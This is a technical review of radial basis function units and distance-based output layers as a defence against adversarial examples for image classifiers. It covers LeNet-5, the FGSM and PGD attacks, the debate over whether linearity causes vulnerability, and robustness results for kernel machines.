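# Radial basis function units and distance-based output layers as a defence against adversarial examples

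## Local units, linear units and adversarial attacks

A radial basis function (RBF) unit is a neural network component whose output depends only on the distance between its input and a fixed point, its centre. The output peaks at the centre and fades towards zero as the input moves away. Most neural networks use linear units instead, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and so respond more and more strongly as an input moves in one direction. This difference may affect how vulnerable an image classifier is to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced this vulnerability to linear units and suggested that local units, such as RBF units, might not share it. Researchers have since tried to build classifiers based on that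 suggestion, some by using RBF units throughout and others by changing only the last layer of an ordinary network.

Most of the experiments use images. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel (three if the image is in colour), which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The most common test set is MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. An MNIST image is therefore a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a space with 784 dimensions. In this field, the distance between two images means the distance between their points in that space.

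### The two kinds of unit

A linear unit takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and computes

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training sets the weights w and the offset b in z = w·x + b, where x is the input. A simple nonlinear function usually follows, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Moving the input a distance t in the direction of w raises z by t times the length of w, no matter how far the input has already moved, while moving it at right angles to w does not change z. The inputs that push z above a given threshold therefore fill half of the space, on one side of a flat boundary (a hyperplane), and almost all of that half is far from any training image.

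An RBF unit computes

φ(x) = exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

Here μ is the centre, a point in the input space, and ‖x − μ‖² is the squared Euclidean distance to it, which is the sum of the squared differences over all coordinates. The positive number β sets the width, and a larger β gives a narrower unit. The output is 1 at the centre, one half at a distance of about 0.83/√β, and 1/512 at three times that distance. The response is local because the inputs that push φ above a threshold form a ball around μ, and outside the ball the output falls towards 0 in every direction.

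The name "radial basis function" covers more than this one formula. In *Radial Basis Function Networks*, Lowe (2015), who helped introduce the method, objects to the common belief that the function must be local and Gaussian (the bell-shaped exponential above). He points out that the original work also used non-local functions, which can behave better numerically. Some authors also apply the name to the plain squared distance, which grows instead of fading. Only the fading response is of interest for adversarial examples, and it is easy to recover by taking the exponential of minus the squared distance.

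### RBF networks in the late 1980s

The RBF network came out of the mathematics of curve fitting. Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, treated learning as the problem of drawing a smooth surface through known data points. Suppose there are m data points xᵢ, each with a target value fᵢ. Put one basis function on every data point and add them up with adjustable weights λⱼ:

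s(x) = Σⱼ λⱼ φ(‖x − xⱼ‖)

Requiring that s(xᵢ) = fᵢ at each data point gives m linear equations in m unknown weights. For a large class of functions φ, these equations have exactly one solution if no two data points coincide. An exact fit reproduces the noise in the data, so Broomhead and Lowe used fewer centres than data points and chose the weights that minimise the total squared error. Their model is a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit applies φ to the distance between the input and the unit's centre, and each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values.

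RBF networks were attractive partly because they were easier to train. Networks of linear units learned by backpropagation, which repeatedly computes how the error changes with each weight and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. In the 1980s this was slow, and it could stop at a solution that was only locally the best. If the centres of an RBF network are fixed in advance, linear algebra gives the best output weights directly.

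The other attraction was geometric, since RBF units can separate classes that a flat boundary cannot. In the exclusive-or problem, one of the test cases in the 1988 paper, the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) belong to one class and (0,1) and (1,0) to the other, and no straight line separates them. If RBF units with β = 1 are centred at (0,0) and (1,1), the sum of their outputs is 1 + e⁻² ≈ 1.14 at each centre and 2e⁻¹ ≈ 0.74 at the other two points, so a simple threshold separates the classes. In general, one hidden layer of RBF units can handle a class that occupies several disconnected regions, which according to Broomhead and Lowe would traditionally have taken two hidden layers of linear units.

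Moody and Darken (1989), in *Fast Learning in Networks of Locally-Tuned Processing Units*, presented locality as their network's main advantage. Only a few units respond to any given input, which saves computation. Training first places the centres without the labels, then uses the labels to fit the output weights. The network learned faster than one trained with backpropagation. Wettschereck and Dietterich added that the centres are "interpretable as 'prototypes'". A prototype is a point that represents a class, so a classifier can judge an input by how close it is to typical cases. Prototypes can be learned or chosen by hand, and a class may have one or many.

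### The last layer of a deep network

A modern classifier stacks many layers, and it helps to split the stack in two. All layers before the last form the feature extractor, written f, which turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), the feature vector. The last layer turns the feature vector into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. In a standard network the last layer consists of linear units, so the logit of class k is zₖ = wₖ·f(x) + bₖ, and the class with the largest logit wins. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

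pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is small when p is near 1.

The last layer did not always look like this. LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs published in 1998 for reading handwritten digits, ended in a distance-based output layer, meaning one that scores each class by the distance from the feature vector to a point standing for that class. Its feature extractor produced 84 numbers. For each class k there was a fixed pattern Wₖ of 84 values, every one of them +1 or −1, and the layer computed

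dₖ(x) = ‖f(x) − Wₖ‖²

The network's output was the class with the smallest distance. The designers had drawn each pattern by hand as a stylised picture of its character on a 7 × 12 grid (hence 84). Easily confused characters, such as the letter O and the digit zero, therefore got similar patterns, and a later language-processing step could sort out the confusion. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) describes two ways of training the network. One left the patterns fixed, and the other adjusted them too, which required an extra loss term to keep them from all collapsing onto a single point.

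This layer was hard to train. LeNet-5 passed its features through an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends. On the flat parts, a change in the input barely changes the output, so the gradients used in backpropagation are close to zero. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. The designers got around it by scaling the function (with a constant of 1.7159) so that +1 and −1 fell where the curve bends most. Habib Zadeh and colleagues give the need for such tricks as a main reason softmax with cross-entropy took over. The tricks had also been tuned to MNIST, which made the network hard to reuse on other data.

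Habib Zadeh and colleagues trace the switch to a 2003 conference paper by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, whose network had ten ordinary output units. Cross-entropy trained faster than squared error. With the same kind of two-layer network and the same artificial distortions of the training images, it had an error rate of 0.7% on MNIST, compared with 0.9% for squared error. This comparison changed the loss but not the geometry of the output layer, so it is weak evidence against using distances. Distance-based layers went out of use because the alternative was easier to train, and resistance to attack played no part. The *LeNet* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* now lists RBF output units among the "legacy details that are rarely used today".

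The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions along which the data vary more. Its square is (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ), where v is the feature vector, μ is the centre of a class and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If one feature typically varies by 10 and another, unrelated to it, by 1, then a step of 10 along the first counts as much as a step of 1 along the second. LeNet-5 uses the special case in which Σ is the identity matrix, so every direction counts equally. Habib Zadeh and colleagues generalise this by letting the network learn a separate weighting of directions for each class.

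### What counts as an attack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. For an input x that the classifier gets right, an adversarial example is a valid image x′ that the classifier gets wrong and whose distance from x is at most ε. The number ε is called the perturbation budget, and it is meaningless without a norm, which defines how distance is measured.

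Two norms are most often used to measure the attacker's changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 has size 0.25 in ℓ∞ and 0.25 × √784 = 7 in ℓ2.

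Goodfellow and colleagues judge which budgets are reasonable by starting from the precision of the data. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Experiments allow larger changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common ℓ∞ budget is 0.031, or about 8/255. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, arguing that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits.

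Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how any output changes with any pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different design and different training data, so an attacker can also build examples on a substitute model, without seeing the target's outputs, and then try them on the target.

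Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one that does. Both cases count as correct, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

### How the standard attacks work

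The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. Let J(x, y) be the loss on input x with correct label y. Its gradient with respect to x has one entry per pixel, and the sign of that entry tells the attacker whether brightening or darkening the pixel raises the loss. The attack moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

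The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one pass of backpropagation. For a linear classifier with two classes, its step is exactly the worst change the ℓ∞ budget allows. For more curved models it may not be, because the gradient at x may poorly predict the loss at the perturbed input x′. Surviving FGSM is therefore very weak evidence of robustness.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. At each step the attacker recomputes the gradient, moves a little way uphill in the loss and, if the result has left the allowed region, projects it back to the nearest allowed point:

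x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

Here η is the step size and P is the projection. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient rather than its sign. The attacker often starts from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the attack several times.

Adversarial training uses the same attack methods for defence, by repeatedly generating new adversarial examples against the network's current weights and training on them. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the loss on clean inputs and the loss on their FGSM versions; later work commonly uses PGD instead. Croce and Hein counted adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had defeated by 2020, which makes it the natural baseline for judging other defences.

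FGSM and PGD both follow gradients, so both fail when the gradient is useless. Gradient masking occurs when a defence spoils the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, so that the model looks more robust than it is. Croce and Hein show how easily this can happen. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but softmax then puts the winning class so close to probability 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, and PGD stays where it started. Local units can cause the same problem. The slope of an RBF unit with β = 1 is about 0.74 at distance 1 from the centre and about 10⁻¹⁰ at distance 5. An attack that starts at distance 5 has almost no gradient to follow, whether or not a misclassified image lies within the perturbation budget.

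Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such errors rarer. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and chooses its own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it when too few of the recent steps have helped
- the same method with a different loss, a ratio of differences between logits, which does not change when someone rescales the logits
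- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the decision
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients at all and may query the model 5,000 times for each image

AutoAttack needs no tuning, so results for different models are comparable. Croce and Hein propose it as a "minimal test" for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows exactly how a particular defence works and designs the attack around it. Against a classifier that picks the nearest class centre, the attacker might drop the cross-entropy loss and change the image so that its feature vector moves directly towards the centre of a wrong class. If the classifier also rejects inputs that lie too far from every centre, the attacker also requires the altered image to end up close enough to be accepted. An attack written for softmax classifiers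 does neither, and it can fail even when the classifier is not robust.

### Where the local units go

Designers have put local units in three places. In a shallow model, like the networks of the 1980s, RBF units act directly on the pixels and only a weighted sum follows. Few people have tried the second option, which is to put them in the hidden layers of a deep network. Zhao and Griffin (2016), in *Suppressing the Unusual*, attribute this to the number of parameters, since every unit needs a centre with as many coordinates as its input, and a layer needs many units. They avoided this by applying a one-dimensional bell curve to each feature separately. The third option, used in LeNet-5, is to compute the features with ordinary units and use distances to the class centres only in the last layer.

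## Why linear units are easy to perturb and local units might not be

When Christian Szegedy and other researchers first described adversarial examples for deep networks in 2013, they could only guess at the cause. According to Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), they suspected that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks creates countless tiny pockets of wrong answers, spread through the space of images as densely as rational numbers are among the real numbers. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They reasoned that accidental pockets should differ from one network to the next, but networks with different designs and training data often mislabel the same altered image, and often give it the same wrong label.

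The argument is that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes smaller than the precision of its input, but a linear unit does react because it adds up hundreds or thousands of them. Deep networks built from linear units behave enough like a single linear unit to share the weakness. A unit that responds only near a centre does not behave linearly, so it should resist these small changes. The point about precision is easy to accept, but the other claims need checking.

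### How small changes add up in a linear unit

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input of a linear unit with weights w. The output changes by

w·η = w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the largest possible value of each term is ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by choosing ηᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). No term cancels another, so the total is

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where m is the average magnitude of a weight and ‖·‖₁ denotes the sum of absolute values. The budget stays the same as n grows, but the change in the output grows in proportion to n.

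For an MNIST image, n = 784, so an adversarial perturbation with ε = 0.25 moves the output by 196m. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.25 at random, the terms mostly cancel, and for weights of equal magnitude the typical change is εm√n = 7m, which is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves a general result of this kind: a linear classifier tolerates random noise better than adversarial noise by a factor proportional to √n. This is why a classifier can work well on grainy images and still fail on images with tiny, deliberate changes.

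Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the hiding of messages inside pictures). A linear unit responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended this argument to deep networks by pointing out that engineers make them nearly linear on purpose, because linear behaviour is easier to train. ReLUs are linear on each side of zero, and maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, are also linear in pieces. Engineers tune S-shaped units to stay in their nearly straight middle section. If this makes the whole network nearly linear around an image, one step along the sign of the gradient should be enough to fool it, and this reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image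 can store, FGSM changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε for one digit, the logits of a maxout network followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. If adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets, the label would have changed back and forth as ε varied.

### The same budget against an RBF unit

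With an RBF unit, the perturbation η acts only through the squared distance to the centre μ, which becomes

‖x + η − μ‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + 2η·(x − μ) + ‖η‖²

An attacker who wants to switch the unit off moves every pixel away from the centre, with ηᵢ = ε·sign(xᵢ − μᵢ). The squared distance then rises by

2ε‖x − μ‖₁ + nε²

The term nε² is present even if the input starts exactly on the centre. With n = 784 and ε = 0.25, it equals 49. If an input differs from the centre by 0.1 at every pixel, its squared distance is 7.84, and the attack adds 39.2 + 49, for a total of 96.04. If the unit's width gives the clean input a response of one half, the altered input gets a response of about 0.0002. An attacker who must keep pixel values between 0 and 1 has a somewhat smaller effect. The attacker can therefore switch off an RBF unit easily.

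Switching on the wrong unit is harder than switching off the right one, because the attacker has to move the image towards the wrong unit's centre and can close the gap at each pixel by at most ε. Suppose that centre differs from the image by 1 at 100 pixels and matches it everywhere else. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can reduce the squared distance from 100 to 100 × 0.75² = 56.25. For a unit of the same width as before, this raises the response from 0.00014 to 0.007, still close to zero. To reach one half, the attacker would need to bring all 100 pixels within 0.28 of the centre, which takes an ε of 0.72, enough to redraw the digit. With a linear unit, the attacker can add εmn to the output as easily as subtract it, from any starting point.

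Goodfellow and colleagues describe the difference in terms of precision, the share of a detector's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of true cases that it finds. A linear unit has high recall but lower precision because it responds to everything on one side of a boundary, including strange inputs. An RBF unit has high precision and low recall. Suppose the unit above is centred on an image of a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel darkens 20 pixels and lights up 20 others, so the squared distance from the centre rises from 0 to 40. The unit's response falls from 1 to about 0.03, although any reader would see the same digit. An attacker can use the same sensitivity to distance to switch the unit off.

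A classifier also has to choose between units, and locality helps less there. Let μ be the centre of the right class and ν the centre of a wrong one, and give the two units the same width. The right class wins as long as the following gap is positive:

‖x − ν‖² − ‖x − μ‖² = 2x·(μ − ν) + ‖ν‖² − ‖μ‖²

The ‖x‖² terms cancel, so the gap between the two squared distances is a linear function of x with weights 2(μ − ν), and the εmn argument applies to it. Suppose the two centres differ by 1 at 100 pixels, and the input matches the right centre at 60 of them and the wrong one at 40. The gap is 60 − 40 = 20. Moving the 60 pixels by 0.25 towards the wrong centre reduces the gap by 30, to −10, which flips the decision. Units with different widths produce a curved boundary, but in either case a local unit can keep its output low far from its centre without making the choice between classes any more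 robust.

### What Goodfellow and colleagues measured

They tested this on MNIST by comparing a shallow RBF network with softmax regression (linear units on the pixels, followed by softmax) and a deeper maxout network. The table shows each model's error rate on FGSM images with ε = 0.25 and on 10,000 noise images with pixels drawn from a standard normal distribution. Noise images have no correct class, so they counted any class probability above 0.5 as an error.

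| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence on those errors | Error on noise | Average confidence on those errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0% | – |

The RBF network's average confidence was 60.6% on clean digits, and its drop to 1.2% on fooled digits fits the calculation above. A response of 0.606 corresponds to β‖x − μ‖² ≈ 0.5, and a response of 0.012 to about 4.4. Judging by these averages, the squared distance from a digit to the winning unit's centre was roughly nine times as large for fooled digits as for clean ones. FGSM had pushed the digits away from every centre, and the network then picked the nearest class even though all of them were far away.

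The RBF network's advantage in confidence comes partly from its type of output. With ten classes, the largest softmax probability is always at least 10%, so a confidence of 1.2% is possible only if the ten outputs need not add up to 1. In the noise test, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the maxout network's softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, and its error fell from 98.35% to 68%. The units stayed linear, so that part of the gain did not come from locality.

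The 0% result on noise follows almost directly from the formula. A noise image has a squared length of about 784, so its squared distance from any centre that resembles a digit is at least about that large. Even a unit wide enough to give one half at a squared distance of 100 would give less than 0.005 there. A linear unit's output tends to grow as inputs get further from the data, so it makes confident mistakes. The two kinds of unit do differ here, but nobody would mistake these noise images for digits, so the result is little evidence of how either kind handles small changes to real digits. A network of linear units can also pass the test. One maxout network was trained to make no errors on such noise without losing accuracy on digits, though a single gradient-sign step from a noise image still fooled it.

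"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also uses an RBF network to test its explanation of transfer, the tendency of an example built for one model to fool another. If all networks resemble the same linear classifier, a linear model should repeat a deep network's mistakes more often than an RBF network does. The paper tests this with adversarial examples built on a maxout network. On the examples that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression chose the same wrong class as that network 54.6% of the time, and a shallow RBF network did so 16.0% of the time.

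Much of that difference arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes of any kind. On images that both models in a pair misclassified, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. Dividing the overall agreement rates by these figures shows that the transferred images fooled softmax regression about 65% of the time and the RBF network about 29%. But when the RBF network did err, it chose the same wrong class as softmax regression 53.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that the RBF network has "a strong linear component", as would be expected of a network that compares distances to centres.

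### Whether linearity is the cause

Tanay and Griffin object that εmn is meaningful only relative to the unit's ordinary output, w·x, which can also grow with n. They enlarged the MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits required perturbations of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having about fifty times as many dimensions did not make the images easier to attack.

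The objection is correct for enlarged pictures, because the weights line up with the image equally well at either size. If the weights point in a random direction, the terms of w·x mostly cancel, while the terms the attacker adds do not. An ℓ2 change of about ‖x‖/√n, or 1/28 of the image's norm for 784 pixels, is then enough to flip the sign of the output. So high dimension makes a linear unit fragile when its weights match the image poorly.

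Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that in networks with random weights, a fixed depth and a wide range of layer widths, a small step along the gradient flips the output because the network is very close to linear around the input. The result fails for very deep random networks, which compute nearly constant functions. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the theory to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and showed that one gradient step of about length ‖x‖/√n is enough. These are the strongest results in favour of the linear explanation, but they concern untrained networks, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity.

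Evidence from trained networks is mostly against the idea that adversarial examples work because networks behave linearly. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a way to find exactly which regions a straight line passes through. Lines from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, more than lines of the same length in random directions. Along the FGSM lines, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average, so a linear approximation at the image described the network badly.

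In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training makes a network more linear near the data. To test whether the linearity itself helped, they trained networks with a penalty on the curvature of the loss and no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, under 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy was 0.0% for a normally trained network, 36.3% for one with the penalty and 43.7% for one with adversarial training. This contradicts the slogan that networks are "too linear", but it is compatible with the formula ε‖w‖₁, under which a linear function is sensitive to small changes only when its slope is steep. If steep slopes are the problem, a network can become more robust by flattening out around the data, without any local units.

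Tanay and Griffin also built a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, which shows that linearity is not sufficient for the problem. Their images are 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and either solid black or solid white on the right. A linear classifier learns to use only the right half, so changing its prediction means turning that half grey and then the opposite colour, which a person would notice. They add that FGSM perturbations look different for linear models on MNIST than for large networks. The perturbation for a linear model separating 3s from 7s is easy to see and resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the one that fooled GoogLeNet looks like faint noise.

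"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" argues that adversarial examples appear when the boundary between classes tilts until it runs close to the data, along directions in which the data hardly vary. For linear classifiers, it measures the tilt relative to the classifier that picks the nearest class average. Strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) pushes a linear model towards that classifier. A network with one RBF unit per class, equal widths and centres near the class averages makes nearly the same decisions. So some of the 2014 network's resistance could come from well-placed centres, and the fall in each unit's response with distance may have affected the network's confidence more than its decisions.

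Fawzi and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. In their toy problem, each image shows either a vertical or a horizontal line, and images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier cannot detect the orientation, so it relies on brightness. It classifies every original image correctly, but a tiny change in brightness can make it misclassify an image. A quadratic classifier can detect the orientation.

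They then measured the average size of the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the decision of a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. An RBF SVM adds up RBF units centred on training images. For 4s against 5s from MNIST, with every image scaled to length 1, the average was 0.08 for a linear SVM and 0.32 for an RBF SVM with narrow units. An RBF SVM with wider units reached 0.16, which is less than the 0.24 of a cubic SVM, whose response is not local. On CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, the average was 0.04 for the linear SVM and 0.06 for the best RBF SVM, while the nearest training image of the other class was 0.39 away on average. The SVM figures are upper limits, because the search may have missed smaller changes. They are still better evidence than the confidence scores of 2014, because they concern the decision itself,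 and they suggest that local units help a good deal on digits and very little on photographs.

There is still no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that if networks were nearly linear, attacks with many steps should not beat FGSM by as much as they do. They studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in about 20. Any image is therefore close to one that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. Local units could still help under this account, since a narrow RBF unit is confident only inside a small ball. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025)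 instead proposes that networks are vulnerable because they represent more features than they have neurons. The features overlap, so an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing the others.

### Whether "immune" is the right word

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that RBF networks are "naturally immune to adversarial examples", by which they meant that the networks have low confidence when fooled. On the usual definition, an altered digit that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example even if the classifier's confidence is low. Their RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the test set after FGSM altered it, though some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes, because the paper gives no error rate for this network on clean digits.

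Low confidence is still useful if a person or a program acts on it. A system could decline to answer whenever its largest output falls below a threshold, as some later classifiers do. Whether this would have worked in 2014 depends on how much the network's confidence on clean digits overlapped with its confidence on the adversarial digits it misclassified, which two averages cannot show. Rejection also gives attackers another way to succeed, because anyone who can switch off every unit with a change that people barely mind can make a cheque reader reject every cheque.

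Another result in the same paper makes "immune" an even odder description of the RBF network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger maxout network, whose units are piecewise linear, on FGSM examples. Its error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 was 17.9%, about a third of the RBF network's, and its average confidence on the remaining mistakes was 81.4%. The RBF network, which had no adversarial training, was far less confident in its mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues did not combine the two methods, and they report that every deep RBF model they tried with enough resistance to attack fitted even its training data badly.

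### What a single step can show

The 2014 attacks on the RBF network all took a single step, and single-step attacks can overstate robustness. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 4/255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After adversarial training, the two accuracies were much closer, at 61.0% and 56.9%, because a single step is a good guide to robustness when the loss is nearly linear around the image. A test would need to establish whether it is also a good guide for an RBF network.

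If the FGSM loss is −log φ for the right class's unit, it equals β‖x − μ‖², and the sign of its gradient is the sign of x − μ, so the FGSM step is the worst-case step derived above for switching the unit off. But this loss does not depend on the other centres, so the step may move the image away from the wrong centres as well as the right one. An attacker who aimed at a particular wrong centre could cause more errors, and could also try to make them confident. The 55.4% is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error at that budget, and the 1.2% is the confidence on mistakes caused by an attack that was not designed to produce confident ones.

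*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists checks for whether an attack is stuck. With full access to the model, an attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. An attack that uses gradients should beat one that does not. If the perturbation can be any size, every attack should succeed on every image. A failed check suggests that the attack is stuck and the classifier may not be robust at all. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds another warning sign, a large gap between single-step and multi-step attacks. RBF units need these checks more than most, because their gradients are almost zero far from a centre. Goodfellow and colleagues published the RBF network's result for one kind of attack at one perturbation size, which was normal in 2014. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026)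 ran stronger attacks on related classifiers that score an input by its similarity to every training example.

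## Kernel machines as a modern test of the local-unit claim

A kernel machine classifies an input by comparing it with every training example. It gives each class the score

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. The kernel K measures how similar x is to xᵢ, and the weight αᵢ, which has a separate value for each class, is how much that similarity counts for or against the class. The class with the highest score wins. Two common kernels are

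- the Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²))
- the Laplacian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖/σ)

A Gaussian kernel centred on a training image is an RBF unit with β = 1/(2σ²), where the length scale σ sets the width. A Gaussian kernel machine is therefore a shallow RBF network with one unit per training image, or 60,000 units for MNIST. The Laplacian kernel also decreases with distance, but it has a sharp point at the centre and a longer tail.

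Since the centres are fixed, training only sets the weights, which depend on the loss. Kernel ridge regression uses squared loss, with a target score of 1 for each training image's own class and 0 for the others. The weights α come from a single system of linear equations, (K + λI)α = Y, where K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training images, Y holds the targets and λ is a penalty on complicated functions. With a small λ, the machine fits nearly every training image exactly. An SVM uses hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), where y is +1 or −1. This loss is zero for examples safely on the right side of the boundary, so they get no weight. The examples that do get a weight are called support vectors. Kernel logistic regression uses cross-entropy, which never reaches zero, so every example gets some weight.

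Kernel machines are a good test of locality because the local units act directly on the pixels and the weights are easy to fit. All three losses give convex problems, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. Kernel machines can therefore fit their training data, which the deep RBF models that Goodfellow and colleagues tried could not do.

### The comparison with neural networks

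Yadav and colleagues trained kernel machines and neural networks on five image datasets. FashionMNIST (clothes), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits) have the same format as MNIST. The other two are SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The main comparisons were with a fully connected network and a LeNet with ReLUs, each with standard and adversarial training. A much larger convolutional network, WideResNet-28-10, was also included. For each model they kept the settings with the best clean accuracy on validation images, so they did not select for robustness.

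The white-box attacks were PGD with 100 steps and the first of AutoAttack's four components, a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss. The paper reports the lower of the two accuracies for each model. The table gives its PGD results on KMNIST for some of the models without adversarial training.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ε = 8/255 | ε = 20/255 | ε = 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 0.1% |
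| LeNet | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% | 3.9% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% | 12.5% |

These kernel machines do about as well as LeNet, and much better on FashionMNIST. There, at a perturbation size of 8/255, LeNet kept 26.9% accuracy and WideResNet almost none, while Laplacian ridge regression kept 66.3% and Gaussian logistic regression 72.3%.

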